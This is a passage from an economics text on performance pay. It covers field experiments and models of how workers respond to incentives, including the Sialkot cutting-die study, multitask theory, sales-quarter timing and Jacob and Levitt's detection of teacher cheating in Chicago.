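In September 2013, 31 of the 35 firms that had received the die were still making soccer balls. The researchers reminded all 31 owners of its benefits, told them about a two-pentagon version that was easier to handle, and offered another demonstration. At 15 of these firms, chosen at random, they also explained to the owner why piece-rate workers might resist the die, and offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120, about a month's earnings for each. To earn the full amount, the workers had to show the owner within a month that they could use the new method. The cutter's target was 272 pentagons from one sheet in three minutes.

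Ten of the 15 firms agreed to take part. Two were already using the die, and five of the other eight adopted it.

| | Bonus offered | Reminder only |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 15 | 16 |
| Already using the die | 2 | 3 |
| Not yet using it | 13 | 13 |
| Adopted it within about six months | 5 | 0 |

One firm in the reminder group adopted the die in the following six months. Atkin and colleagues estimate that the offer raised the share of firms using the die by 32 percentage points at first and by 27 points a year later. These estimates compare all firms that received the offer with all firms that did not, so they do not depend on which owners accepted.

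The number of firms is very small, and a single firm in the bonus group moves the result by almost seven points. Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. If the same five firms would have adopted the die anyway, a random draw would have about a 2% chance of putting all five among the 13 in the bonus group. This calculation ignores the fact that the researchers sorted firms into similar groups before the draw. The later result is weaker, and on one stricter measure of adoption it is not quite significant even at the 10% level.

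It is harder to say which part of the offer worked. The bonus gave the cutter a reason to show what the die could do, but it also let the owner see the result in person. After watching a cutter get 275 pentagons from a sheet, an owner no longer needs the cutter's advice.

### Why owners could not tell honest advice from self-serving advice

Any owner could work out that a slower die was bad for a piece-rate cutter, and so had reason to distrust the cutters' advice. Atkin and colleagues use a model to explain why an owner might listen anyway. In the model, the owner sets a piece rate before a new tool arrives. The cutter learns what the tool can do and tells the owner whether it is good or bad. The owner then decides whether to adopt it, and finds out the truth only after the work is done.

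In the 2014 version, a cutter with speed s who puts in effort e makes s·e pieces and earns b for each. The cutter finds the effort as bad as losing e²/2 in pay, so the cutter does best by choosing e = b·s, for a net benefit of b²s²/2. The owner makes m − b on each piece, where m is the selling price less materials, so total profit is b·s²·(m − b).

Suppose the old tool has s = 1 and m = 2, which makes b = 1 the owner's best piece rate. A new tool can be slower (s = 0.9) or faster (s = 1.1). If it saves material, m rises to 2.4. The owner knows only how likely each kind of tool is.

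| Tool, with the piece rate at 1 | Owner's estimate of its likelihood | Owner's profit | Cutter's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tool | – | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| New tool, slower and saves nothing | 60% | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| New tool, slower but saves material | 10% | 1.13 | 0.41 |
| New tool, faster and saves nothing | 30% | 1.21 | 0.61 |

The cutter loses the same amount from either slow tool, so the cutter will call both bad. After hearing that a tool is bad, the owner thinks it is six times as likely to save nothing as to save material. Adopting it would bring an average profit of only 0.86, so the owner keeps the old tool.

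The owner still does better by following the cutter's advice, which brings an average profit of 1.06, compared with 1.00 for refusing every new tool and 0.96 for accepting every one. The advice is reliable about fast tools, where the cutter and the owner agree, but following it means the owner misses out on the slow tool that saves material.

A small change in pay removes the conflict. Suppose the owner promises in advance to pay 1.2 per piece if the new tool saves material. The cutter's net benefit from that tool rises to 0.58, which is more than the old tool gives, so the cutter now recommends the new one. The owner's profit rises to 1.17 because the cutter works harder at the higher rate. The cutter also can't gain by praising a slow tool that saves nothing, since the owner will see that material costs have not fallen and will pay only the old rate.

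The researchers could not test this contract directly because the firms would not share the production records it required. They offered a one-time bonus instead, which in theory works if it exceeds the earnings the cutter expects to lose. If earnings fall by 5%, a month's pay covers about 20 months of losses. The cutter who refused the bonus may have expected the die to slow him down more than that, or to cause trouble with the owner.

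### Why owners did not change the pay themselves

In the example, before the tool arrives, promising a higher rate raises the owner's expected profit by only 0.017, or less than 2%. The promise would gain the owner 0.17 if the tool turned out to be slow but saved material, and the owner sees only a 10% chance of that. If the promise would lead to resentment, bargaining or awkward precedents that reduce profit by more than 0.017, the owner does better not to make it.

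When the researchers asked owners why they had not paid extra for using the die, the most common answer, from 6 of 18, was that workers would expect more such payments in future. Others said that workers would think it unfair or that the idea had not occurred to them. Most cutters felt it was not their place to suggest changes in pay. Piece rates rarely changed for any reason. Of 24 firms with complete records, ten left the head cutter's rate unchanged for 13 months while prices rose by 8.4%. Most rates were also round numbers such as 1, 1.5 or 2 rupees, and making up a 5% loss on a rate of 1.5 rupees would take a raise of only about 0.08 rupees.

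An owner who never changes the piece rate also gives workers some protection from the ratchet effect, which encourages them to accept tools that make them faster, though they still have a reason to oppose tools that make them slower. The previous new die in Sialkot, introduced in 1994, cut two pentagons at a time instead of one. It was faster but saved no material, and the cutters benefited because few firms changed their pay. All 14 owners who could remember said they had adopted it within six months of hearing about it, and 23 of 24 recalled no resistance from cutters. These are recollections from 20 years later, but the contrast with the new die is what the model predicts.

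Atkin and colleagues think most owners knew they could change the pay but did not expect it to be worthwhile. They acknowledge that the results fit equally well with owners never having thought of it. In their model, the piece rate is fixed before the die arrives, but the real owners had the die for 15 months and could have raised the rate at any time. So the model explains their behaviour only if they were still reluctant to change pay after seeing the die demonstrated.

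### Other explanations for the low adoption

The benefits of the die varied widely between firms. It was clearly valuable to the largest adopter, since that firm kept ordering more and eventually used it for all its production. But a firm near the bottom of the range would save only about $37 a month, so some of the smaller producers may have had good reason not to adopt it.

Another possibility is that the bonus worked as a subsidy, covering a retraining cost that had put owners off. Atkin and colleagues test this by counting the bonuses as a real cost of adoption, which brings the total to $428. For that cost alone to explain why firms had not adopted, about nine in ten of the non-adopters would have to discount future savings at more than 13.8% a month, but the firms reported interest rates of 9 to 25% a year. Doubts about the die and hidden costs could explain some of the delay, but the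 researchers argue that these cannot explain both the low initial adoption and the strong response to such a small payment.

Inattention is harder to rule out. The reminder group heard about the die again, and none of its 13 non-users adopted it in the next six months, so a reminder was not enough. But in the bonus group, the researchers also explained the conflict of interest to the owner, supplied 20 sheets of rexine for practice, and came back a month later to test the workers. A group that received everything except the bonus would have shown how much the money mattered, though 31 firms were too few to divide further.

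The experiment also cannot show how often cutters lied. Cutters can block the die equally well by giving a false report, openly refusing to use it, or using it badly on purpose, and a bonus could persuade them to stop doing any of these. The researchers accept that a model in which cutters impose costs directly, through refusal or misuse, may make similar predictions. The study gives fairly good evidence that the conflict over pay held back adoption, but much less evidence that it did so mainly through false reports.

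### Telling supervisors what they already believe

The Sialkot owners could check a report by counting the pentagons from a sheet. Often, though, a firm can compare a worker's report only with a supervisor's opinion. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that paying workers for matching that opinion gives them a reason to conform to it, even though the firm only wanted them to put in effort.

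Suppose a supervisor has to estimate how many days a job will take. The supervisor's estimate has a random error with variance 4, so it is typically off by about two days. A worker who looks into the job can produce an equally accurate estimate with an independent error. Averaging the two estimates would reduce the variance to 2.

The firm cannot see whether the worker looked into the job, so it compares the worker's report with the supervisor's estimate and deducts the square of the difference from the worker's pay. This works well if the worker has no idea what the supervisor thinks. Both estimates centre on the truth, so the worker's honest finding is also the best guess at the supervisor's estimate.

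Now suppose the worker finds that the job will take 16 days, but a remark by the supervisor hints at 10. The worker's finding predicts the supervisor's estimate with an error variance of 4 + 4 = 8, because both people can be wrong. If the hint also has an error variance of 8, it predicts the estimate equally well, so the worker earns the most on average by reporting the midpoint, 13.

| What the worker knows of the supervisor's estimate | Worker's report | Error variance of the supervisor's best final estimate |
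|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 2 |
| A hint of 10, with error variance 8 | 13 | 3 |
| That it is exactly 10 | 10 | 4 |

A supervisor who understands this still cannot fully correct for it without knowing what hint the worker picked up. The supervisor can double the report and subtract their own estimate, which leaves the worker's finding plus the error in the hint, with a variance of 4 + 8 = 12. Combining this result with the supervisor's estimate lowers the variance of that estimate from 4 to 3, half the improvement that an honest report would bring.

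A worker who knows exactly what the supervisor thinks has no reason to look into the job and can just repeat that opinion, so the firm gets neither effort nor new information for its money. A rater who can guess a reviewer's opinion is similarly tempted to repeat it instead of judging the output. In the example, larger deductions would not help, because the same report would still pay the most. The supervisor could help by not sharing an opinion until the worker has reported.

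A flat salary would remove a worker's reason to distort the report, but also the reason to investigate. Prendergast concludes that a firm may sometimes do best to give up incentive pay in order to get honest reports, and that the pressure to conform is likely to make decisions more centralized.

Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute that firms have to choose between effort and honest reporting. They show that a well-designed contract can get workers to do both. In the example, the firm could ask the worker for the finding and the hint separately, average the two, and base pay on how close the average comes to the supervisor's estimate. Honest answers would let the supervisor learn that the finding was 16, and the worker would lose nothing by giving them. But any other two numbers with the same average would pay equally well.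 The firm would also need to know how reliable such hints are, and the worker would have to admit to having guessed what the supervisor thought.

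## Neglecting the work that is not counted

Honest workers can still respond to performance pay in ways that hurt their employer. Most jobs contain several tasks, and a performance measure usually covers only some of them. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend more time drilling basic skills and less on writing and discussion. The scores and the teacher's pay go up, but the pupils may get a worse education.

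Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) used this example in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* to introduce what became the standard model of the problem. They wanted to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they can measure output well. In the linear contract, an employer who can measure output without noise should set the strongest possible incentive. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that this can be wrong if the worker also has tasks that nobody can measure.

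### Two tasks that compete for effort

Suppose a worker has one task that the firm counts and another that it cannot count. On a flat salary, the worker puts 2 units of effort into each, because doing some work is more pleasant than doing none. (The linear contract assumed that a worker on a flat salary does nothing. That was harmless with one task, but here the unpaid effort is what the firm stands to lose.)

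If the worker changes effort on the counted task by x and on the other by z, the change is as bad for the worker as losing

x²/2 + z²/2 + k·x·z

in pay. When k is positive, working harder on one task makes further effort on the other more tiring. With a bonus of b per unit on the counted task and nothing on the other, the worker does best where

x + k·z = b and z + k·x = 0.

The second equation gives z = −k·x, so the worker takes k units of effort away from the uncounted task for every unit added to the counted one. Putting this into the first equation gives x = b/(1 − k²).

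Now let a unit of effort be worth 1 to the firm on the counted task and v on the uncounted one. Leaving risk aside, the best bonus is

b = 1 − k·v,

which is the value of a unit of counted effort less the value of the effort it displaces. The table uses k = 0.5.

| Bonus b | Effort on counted task | Effort on uncounted task | Added cost to worker | Net gain if v = 1 | Net gain if v = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
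| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.67 | 1.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | −0.17 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0 | −0.67 |

If the uncounted task is worth twice as much as the counted one, the best bonus is zero, even though the firm measures the counted task perfectly. If it is worth more than that, the formula gives a negative bonus, which is a charge for counted output. But when workers can lower the count without extra effort, as they often can, a charge would only encourage them to do so, and the best bonus is still zero.

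Tasks can also help each other. If drilling arithmetic makes it easier for a teacher to teach problem-solving, k is negative and the firm should pay more than 1.

### When attention moves freely

Holmstrom and Milgrom concentrate on an extreme case in which the worker cares only about total hours, not how they are divided between tasks. This worker spends each hour on whichever task pays more, and so does both only if they pay the same at the margin. If one task pays nothing because nobody can measure it, the other must also pay nothing for the worker to do both. A smaller bonus does not help, since even one cent an hour would lead the worker to spend every hour on the counted task.

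They apply this to home renovation, where contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. The homeowner also wants courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice, but cannot measure these for a contract. If the job is worthless without them, a flat fee is best, even for a contractor who does not mind risk. Commercial building is more standardized, so the buyer can specify and check quality, and contracts often reward punctuality. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge another possible explanation, that homeowners often change the design partway through, which would make a deadline clause useless.

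The argument for a flat fee holds only if the contractor is willing to do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. A contractor who would do almost nothing for a flat fee alone needs another reason to work, such as a reputation to protect.

### Baker's measure of distortion

Economists also wanted a way to compare imperfect measures. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) characterizes a performance measure by its distortion and its risk. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) gives a simple version that leaves out risk.

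The worker chooses efforts a = (a₁, a₂). Their value to the principal is f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, but pay depends on the measure g·a = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂. The cost of effort is |a|²/2, or half of a₁² + a₂². At a bonus rate b, the worker does best by choosing a = b·g. Value less the cost of effort, which economists call the surplus, is then

b·(f·g) − b²·|g|²/2,

and setting the derivative to zero gives the best rate,

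b = (f·g)/|g|².

Take f = (1, 1) and g = (1, 0), so that both tasks matter equally but the firm counts only the first. The best rate is 1. At that rate, the worker puts one unit of effort into the first task and none into the second, which produces a value of 1 at a cost of 0.5, for a surplus of 0.5. One unit of effort on each task would produce a value of 2 at a cost of 1, for a surplus of 1.

| Value f | Measure g | Best rate b | Worker's effort | Surplus | Attainable surplus |
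|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (10, 0) | 0.1 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.6 | (0.6, 1.2) | 0.9 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Counting in units a tenth of the size changes only the bonus rate. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) shows that the share of the attainable surplus equals the squared cosine of the angle between f and g, so it is one half at 45 degrees. In the last row of the table, half of the worker's effort goes into an activity that raises the measure but is worth nothing to the firm. This is a case of gaming, which means raising the performance measure in ways that add little or nothing to what the principal values.

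A measure can also track value closely and still be a poor basis for pay. Gibbons gives the example of a division's accounting earnings and the firm's share price. Both rise and fall with the business cycle, but a manager paid on earnings has reason to ignore long-run projects.

With f = (1, 1) and g = (1, 0), Baker's formula gives a full bonus, whereas Holmstrom and Milgrom's home contractor should get none. The results differ because the models assume different costs of effort. In Baker's version, as Gibbons notes, the tasks don't compete for the worker's attention. The worker also does nothing unpaid, so the bonus takes no effort away from the second task. The missing 0.5 is surplus that the worker wouldn't have produced without the bonus either. This version can therefore make a bonus look safe in a job where people already take unpaid care over quality. It can also make a bonus look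 less useful than it is. In an example from Budde with the same f and g as the last row, effort on either task makes the other easier, and the measure achieves three quarters of the attainable surplus instead of half.

### Secret inspections in Chinese factories

To see whether workers trade quality for quantity, researchers have to measure quality without the workers knowing. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, did this in five factories in Fujian, China, with 126 workers who packed products or assembled simple parts for clocks, alarms and GPS devices. The factories recorded each worker's output but inspected at most 5% of it and did not record who made the faulty pieces. Raters are in a similar position when a company counts their comparisons but rarely checks them. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every piece and traced defects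 to individual workers.

Each session typically lasted three days, beginning with a period of normal pay. A random half of the workers then got a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, while the rest got a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. In the next round the two groups swapped. The bonuses came to about 40% of base pay.

Output was about 18% higher with the bonus than with the encouraging letter. (Hong and colleagues give 16.2%, which is a difference in logarithms, like Lazear's figures for Safelite.) Defects averaged 0.9% of all possible mistakes under normal pay, 1.2% with the encouraging letter and 1.6% with the bonus. The defect rate was therefore about a third higher with the bonus than with the letter, but the difference is statistically significant only at the 10% level.

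A regression that compares workers with themselves gives a much larger rise in the defect rate, 72.4%, significant at the 1% level. But it uses the logarithm of the defect rate, and about a quarter of the hourly records had no defects. Since zero has no logarithm, Hong and colleagues added a tiny number to every rate, which makes a change from no defects to one look very large. They report that their results hold when they vary this number. That supports the finding that quality fell, but the raw averages are a better guide to how far it fell.

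The fall came from the three factories that paid a flat hourly wage. The bonus raised output there by about a third compared with the letter, and defects rose sharply. In the two factories that already paid piece rates, output rose by only about 4%, and the change in defects was not significant. Hong and colleagues suggest that piece-rate workers were already working close to their limit. These workers may also have been cutting corners before the experiment began. The comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers did not randomize base pay and the factories differed in their products and tasks.

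Output was higher with the bonus even after subtracting the faulty clocks. The study does not calculate whether the factories gained, which would depend on the size of the bonus and the cost of letting a faulty clock through. The workers also had reason to think the bonus was a one-time opportunity. A permanent bonus might have led to more customer complaints and then to closer inspection.

### Where quality held up

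Hong and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Hossain and List in one of the same factories. It too offered a bonus for quantity, but on tasks where managers could observe quality, and quality did not fall. The shared factory makes the comparison useful, though the tasks were different.

Visibility also seems to have mattered when the *Journal of Public Economics* paid referees to submit their reports on time. According to Hong and colleagues' summary of the study by Chetty, Saez and Sándor, the referees became much faster, and the quality of their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, did not change. Their reports to the authors, who did not know their names, became slightly shorter. A shorter report isn't necessarily worse, but if the referees did save effort, they did so where it could not harm their reputation.

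Faults were also fairly easy to find in the work of Safelite's installers and Shearer's planters. The installers had to redo bad jobs without pay, and the quality of the planters' work held up on piece rates.

Some workers take care over quality even when they are not paid for it. In an experiment by Hossain and Li, workers responded to a generous piece rate by improving the quality of their work, although their income did not depend on quality. Hong and colleagues caution that some studies of this kind used temporary or irregular workers, so goodwill during a short job may be weak evidence of how people behave in a permanent one.

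### What a principal can do

The obvious remedy is to measure the neglected task as well. With f = (1, 1), a second measure that counts only the second task would let the firm pay for both and reach the full surplus of 1. But a noisy second measure can weaken the incentive on the first task. In the earlier linear contract example, the best rate was 1 for a perfect measure but only 0.2 for a very noisy one. If the worker can shift attention freely and the firm needs equal amounts of both tasks, it has to pay the same rate for each, and the best common rate is 0.2. A new measure also gives workers another record to alter. Hong and colleagues suggest that a principal who cannot pay for quality should at least observe it, and perhaps publish the results.

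A firm can instead give the tasks to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that even with two identical workers, it is best to put the easily measured tasks in one job with strong incentives and the others in a second job with weaker ones. A factory could, for example, pay operators by the piece and have someone else maintain the machines. But some tasks can't be split this way, because the person who makes a part must also be the one who takes care over it. Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that their model exaggerates how freely a firm can divide work. Corts (2007) finds that when the multitask problem is severe, making teams jointly responsible for results can work better than holding individuals accountable.

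Weakening the bonus protects the uncounted task but reduces effort on the counted one. The firm can recover some of that effort with rules that limit competing activities, such as a ban on personal calls or on selling other companies' products. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that such rules are most useful where performance is hard to measure, which may be why bureaucracies have so many. They cite research showing that electronics companies tended to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent agents, when individual sales were hard to measure. This finding fits the theory but does not test it directly.

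Hiring can make a strong bonus safer. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (2026) shows in a model that a company may do best to appoint a manager who cares more than its investors do about a badly measured goal. The company can then pay strongly for profit, because the bonus offsets the manager's preference for that goal. In practice, the company would have to identify such a manager, and any candidate could claim to care.

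Supervisors can also judge what a count leaves out. At Lincoln Electric, the piece rate rewarded output, but about half of a worker's pay was a bonus based on a supervisor's view of the worker's cooperation, dependability and innovation. As with Wall Street's year-end bonuses, workers have to trust the employer to pay, and Gibbons explains that the employer's reputation must be worth more to it than the money it would save by not paying. Workers can more easily believe this of an employer who expects to keep them for years than of one who hires them for a single task. Even when workers trust the employer, the bonus gives them a reason to agree with their supervisor, as in Prendergast's model.

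## Distorting the record through timing, false reports, collusion and sabotage

The factory workers in Fujian made more mistakes when they could earn a bonus, but they also produced more. Some workers can raise their pay without producing more, because they have some control over the record of their work. A salesperson can persuade a customer to sign in March instead of April, and a teacher can correct a pupil's answers after a test. If pay depends on how workers compare with each other, they can all agree to work less hard, or one of them can make a rival's work look bad.

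| Method | What the worker does | What the employer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Moves a real result into the period where it pays more | A genuine result with an ordinary date |
| False report | Records a result that did not happen | A good result |
| Collusion | Agrees with colleagues to keep output low | Similar, modest output from everyone |
| Sabotage | Lowers a rival's output or rating | A rival who seems to have done poor work |

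No single check catches all four kinds of distortion. An auditor who checks whether each sale took place will catch invented sales, but not real ones that were closed a few weeks early.

### Closing deals in the right quarter

Workers can earn more by moving results between periods if the same result pays more in one period than in another. A bonus for reaching a threshold creates this incentive, because the sale that reaches the threshold earns the whole bonus and the next sale adds nothing to it. An accelerating commission does too, because it pays a higher rate once the quarter's sales pass a certain level.

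Enterprise software vendors sell large, expensive systems to companies, and their salespeople depend on commission. Kwak (2014), in *The Cost of Comp Plans*, draws on his time at two such firms. He says a system can take years to sell, and that only sales territory matters as much to a salesperson as the commission plan. After such a long negotiation, a salesperson can often move the signing a few weeks earlier or later.

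Suppose a vendor pays salespeople 5% on the first $1 million they sell in a quarter and 15% on everything above that. One salesperson has already sold $1 million this quarter and is negotiating a $400,000 deal. The customer would normally sign early next quarter, when the deal would earn the salesperson only 5%.

| When the customer signs | Price | Commission | Left for the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
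| Next quarter, at full price | $400,000 | $20,000 | $380,000 |
| This quarter, at full price | $400,000 | $60,000 | $340,000 |
| This quarter, with 30% off | $280,000 | $42,000 | $238,000 |

The salesperson more than doubles the commission by offering 30% off for an early signature, but this leaves the vendor $142,000 worse off. Any discount below two-thirds would still pay the salesperson more than waiting. Someone who has sold very little this quarter has the opposite incentive, to delay deals so that they count towards a better quarter.

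Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied salespeople who earned an accelerating commission at a leading enterprise software vendor. They accepted significantly lower prices in quarters when they had a financial reason to close the deal. Larkin estimates that this mispricing cost the vendor 6 to 8% of its revenue. Larkin's checks indicate that the pattern is not explained by the vendor deliberately cutting prices to win customers who would not pay the full amount.

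The estimate covers one vendor and only the cost of bad prices. The high rates at the top may also have made people sell more or kept the best salespeople from leaving, so the vendor might not have earned 6 to 8% more under another pay plan.

The vendor can detect this behaviour only by comparing each discount with what the salesperson stood to gain by closing that quarter. It could also remove the motive by paying the same rate on every sale. At a flat 8%, the deal in the example would earn the salesperson $32,000 next quarter at full price and $22,400 now with the discount, so the salesperson would wait. But 8% is a much weaker incentive than 15% for someone who has already sold $1 million. Paying 15% on every sale would restore that incentive but cost an extra $100,000 a quarter for each salesperson who sells $1 million. The vendor could recover the money by lowering salaries, but then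 its salespeople would bear more risk.

A firm can also require a manager to approve large discounts, but this works less well if the manager has a quota too. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, used pay data from 244 firms to study sales managers who were close to their quotas. Such a manager benefits from keeping a poor performer or lowering that person's quota, even if the firm doesn't benefit. Benson estimates that managers' interest in their own quotas explains 13 to 15% of these decisions.

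Paying bonuses in advance can backfire. Some behavioural economists have proposed doing this and taking the money back from anyone who misses the target, on the theory that people work harder to avoid a loss. Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2025), in *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, tested this at 294 car dealerships by randomly choosing which ones got their sales bonuses in advance and keeping the financial incentives otherwise the same. Advance payment lowered sales by an estimated 5%, a loss of $45 million in revenue over four months. The researchers argue that this can happen because advance payment gives people a stronger reason to game the target.

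### Delaying reports of trainees without jobs

Public agencies also respond to thresholds. Under the Job Training Partnership Act, a US federal programme, local agencies trained people for work and could win awards for good results. They had some choice over when to formally end a trainee's enrolment and report whether that person had a job.

Suppose an agency wins an award if at least 70% of the trainees it reports in a year have jobs. Near the end of the year, it has reported 85 trainees, and 60 of them (70.6%) have jobs. Five more have finished their training without finding work. Reporting them now would lower the figure to 66.7% and lose the award, so the agency keeps them enrolled until the new year. An agency with jobs for only 50 of its 85 trainees cannot win the award this year, so it reports all its remaining trainees without jobs now to give itself a better start on the next.

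In both cases the government sees accurate reports about real people. If agencies only choose dates, the main harm is that some awards go to the wrong agencies. Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, asked whether choosing dates also took staff time and other resources away from useful work, and found that it had a negative effect on the organization's true goal.

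A fixed reporting date, such as one year after enrolment, would stop the agency from choosing when to report. It would also give the agency more reason to favour applicants who were likely to find work anyway, since it could no longer move the others' results to a different year.

Employers usually can't observe gaming directly, so Courty and Marschke also proposed a statistical test, which compares how closely a measure tracks the true goal before and after pay depends on the measure. Suppose agencies' placement rates reflect the real benefit to trainees plus luck, which are unrelated and vary equally between agencies. The correlation between the placement rate and the benefit is then 1/√2, or about 0.71. If gaming adds variation that is unrelated to benefit and luck and as large as both combined, the correlation falls to 1/√4, or 0.5. Their paper *A General Test of Gaming* reports evidence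 consistent with such a fall in data from a public-sector organization.

This test can miss a lot. If every agency inflates its placement rate by the same five points, the correlation does not change. The employer also needs a measure of the true goal, such as what trainees earn later, although it could collect this for a small sample.

### Teachers who changed test answers

Agencies that choose their reporting dates still report real outcomes, but some teachers or administrators in Chicago's public schools made up results by cheating on their pupils' tests. They could change answers on the sheets, tell pupils the answers during the test, or teach the exact questions beforehand. Exams reached the schools a week or two early. After the tests, staff "cleaned" the answer sheets by erasing stray marks and darkening faint answers, which gave them an easy chance to change some answers.

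In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) used pupils' answers to each question on the city's reading and maths tests from 1993 to 2000. They looked for classes with both unusual changes in scores and suspicious answers. They couldn't check for erasures because they didn't have the answer sheets.

Cheating raises this year's scores without teaching the pupils anything, so the class should show a large gain followed by a very small gain or a fall. For each class, Jacob and Levitt calculated

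(rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²,

where a rank of 0.95 means a larger gain than 95% of classes. A class with ranks of 0.95 and then 0.10 scores 1.71, compared with 0.50 for a class that is average in both years. A class with a very good teacher should keep more of its gain and so get a lower score.

To find suspicious answers, they estimated how likely each pupil was to choose each answer, based on the pupil's background and scores in other years. They then searched for the least likely block of identical answers in each class. If fifteen pupils in a weak class all give the same correct answers to the last five questions, which are usually the hardest, it is unlikely to be chance. They also measured how closely pupils' answers matched across the whole test, whether the answers matched much more on some questions than others, and whether pupils missed easy questions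 while getting hard ones right.

### From suspicious patterns to an estimate

A class can show suspicious answers or extreme score changes by chance, without any cheating, so Jacob and Levitt's estimate depends on how often the two occur together. In most classes they are almost unrelated, but among the classes with the most suspicious answers, the share with extreme score changes rises sharply.

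With 1,000 classes, for example, the method would look at the 50 with the most suspicious answers. If the weak relationship found in ordinary classes continued to the extreme, perhaps 3 of these 50 would also have extreme score changes. If 14 did, the method would estimate that 11 cheated, or 1.1% of all classes, but it couldn't identify which 11 of the 14 they were. This estimate is valid only if the relationship in honest classes is the same at the extreme as in the middle.

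Jacob and Levitt estimate that 1.1 to 2.1% of classes cheated on any given test, depending on where they drew the line for "extreme" and "suspicious". They estimate that 3.4 to 5.6% cheated on at least one of the year's four tests, which they summarize as 4 to 5%.

When the researchers assigned pupils to imaginary classes at random, the method found no cheating, as it should. But it missed much of the cheating they simulated by changing pupils' answers. When they corrected a block of three answers for a quarter of the class, the method detected the change only 4% of the time. With six answers for half the class, it detected fewer than 60% of cases. Spreading the corrections around the test lowered these figures to 2% and 34%. The true rate of cheating is therefore probably higher than the estimate.

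In these simulations, an excellent teacher who raised scores by six questions for half the class looked like a cheater only 2% of the time. Even so, a school system should not punish anyone based on the screening alone. Suppose that among 1,000 classes, 50 have excellent teachers like this one and 10 have a cheater whom the method catches half the time. It would flag five cheaters and one excellent teacher, so about one accusation in six would be false.

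### Retesting the suspicious classes

In spring 2002, the Chicago school system let Jacob and Levitt check their method on more than 100 classes. A few weeks after the ordinary test, pupils took a second test under controls that prevented cheating. The table gives their average gains since spring 2001. Across the whole city, pupils gained an average of 14.3 points in reading and 16.9 in maths on the ordinary test.

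| Type of class | Reading gain, ordinary test | Reading gain, retest | Maths gain, ordinary test | Maths gain, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and large gains | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains without suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| Chosen at random (subjects combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 | 14.5 | 12.2 |

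This is strong evidence that the screening works. Classes chosen for their large gains were likely to lose some of them on the retest, because luck had probably helped the first time. But those with ordinary answers kept nearly all of their gains.

The harm from cheating is clearest in the classes with suspicious answers but ordinary gains. They looked about average on the first test, so the school system had no reason to step in. The retest showed that their pupils had learned only about half as much as a typical class does in a year. Chicago used the retest results to start disciplinary action against some teachers, principals and other staff.

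### How cheating responded to pressure

Before 1996, parents and teachers mainly used the test to see how a child was doing. A new head of the school system then introduced two policies that attached consequences to the scores. A school went on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached the national norm in reading. If it did not improve, it could be closed and its staff dismissed or reassigned. Pupils in certain grades also had to reach a minimum score to move up to the next grade.

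Cheating rose in weak classes and did not change significantly in strong ones, which were at little risk under either policy. For a class one standard deviation below average, probation raised the estimated chance of cheating on a given test by about 0.65 percentage points, and the promotion rule raised it by about 0.43. (Jacob and Levitt's text mistakenly swaps these two figures, as their regression table shows.) These are large increases relative to the average rate of 1.1%. Yet no elementary school on probation lost its staff in those years, and the promotion rule had no direct effect on teachers' pay.

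Opportunity seems to matter as well. Cheating was about 50% more likely where teachers tested their own pupils. It was 65% less likely in classes that combined two grades, where the teacher would have had to deal with two different tests. These figures compare existing classes, though, and only third-grade teachers were allowed to test their own pupils, so part of the first difference may come from something else about third grade.

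Bringing in outside staff to give the test and collect the answer sheets would prevent much of this cheating at fairly low cost, but schools under pressure would still have other ways to raise their scores. Jacob and Levitt cite research showing that schools tried to get pupils to eat more calories on test days and were especially likely to suspend disruptive pupils during testing periods. They also noticed classes in which nearly every pupil's test ended with a long run of the same letter, apparently because someone had filled in the blanks or told pupils to do so. This could only help, because wrong guesses carried no penalty. Jacob and Levitt did not count it as cheating, since a teacher could defend it as good test technique.

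### Why relative pay rewards a low average

In Chicago, cheating in one class did not directly reduce anyone else's pay, but when pay depends on how workers compare, each has a reason to care about colleagues' results. Employers have a good reason to pay this way. On a fruit farm, for example, comparing pickers with others in the same field protects their pay when a poor field lowers everyone's output.

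Suppose ten pickers share a field, and each can pick 5 or 10 kilos an hour. The farm pays each picker $8 an hour multiplied by the ratio of their output to the field's average.

| Output per hour | Pay of a picker at 10 kilos | Pay of a picker at 5 kilos |
|---|---|---|
| All ten pick 5 kilos | – | $8.00 |
| One picks 10, nine pick 5 | $14.55 | $7.27 |
| Nine pick 10, one picks 5 | $8.42 | $4.21 |
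| All ten pick 10 kilos | $8.00 | – |

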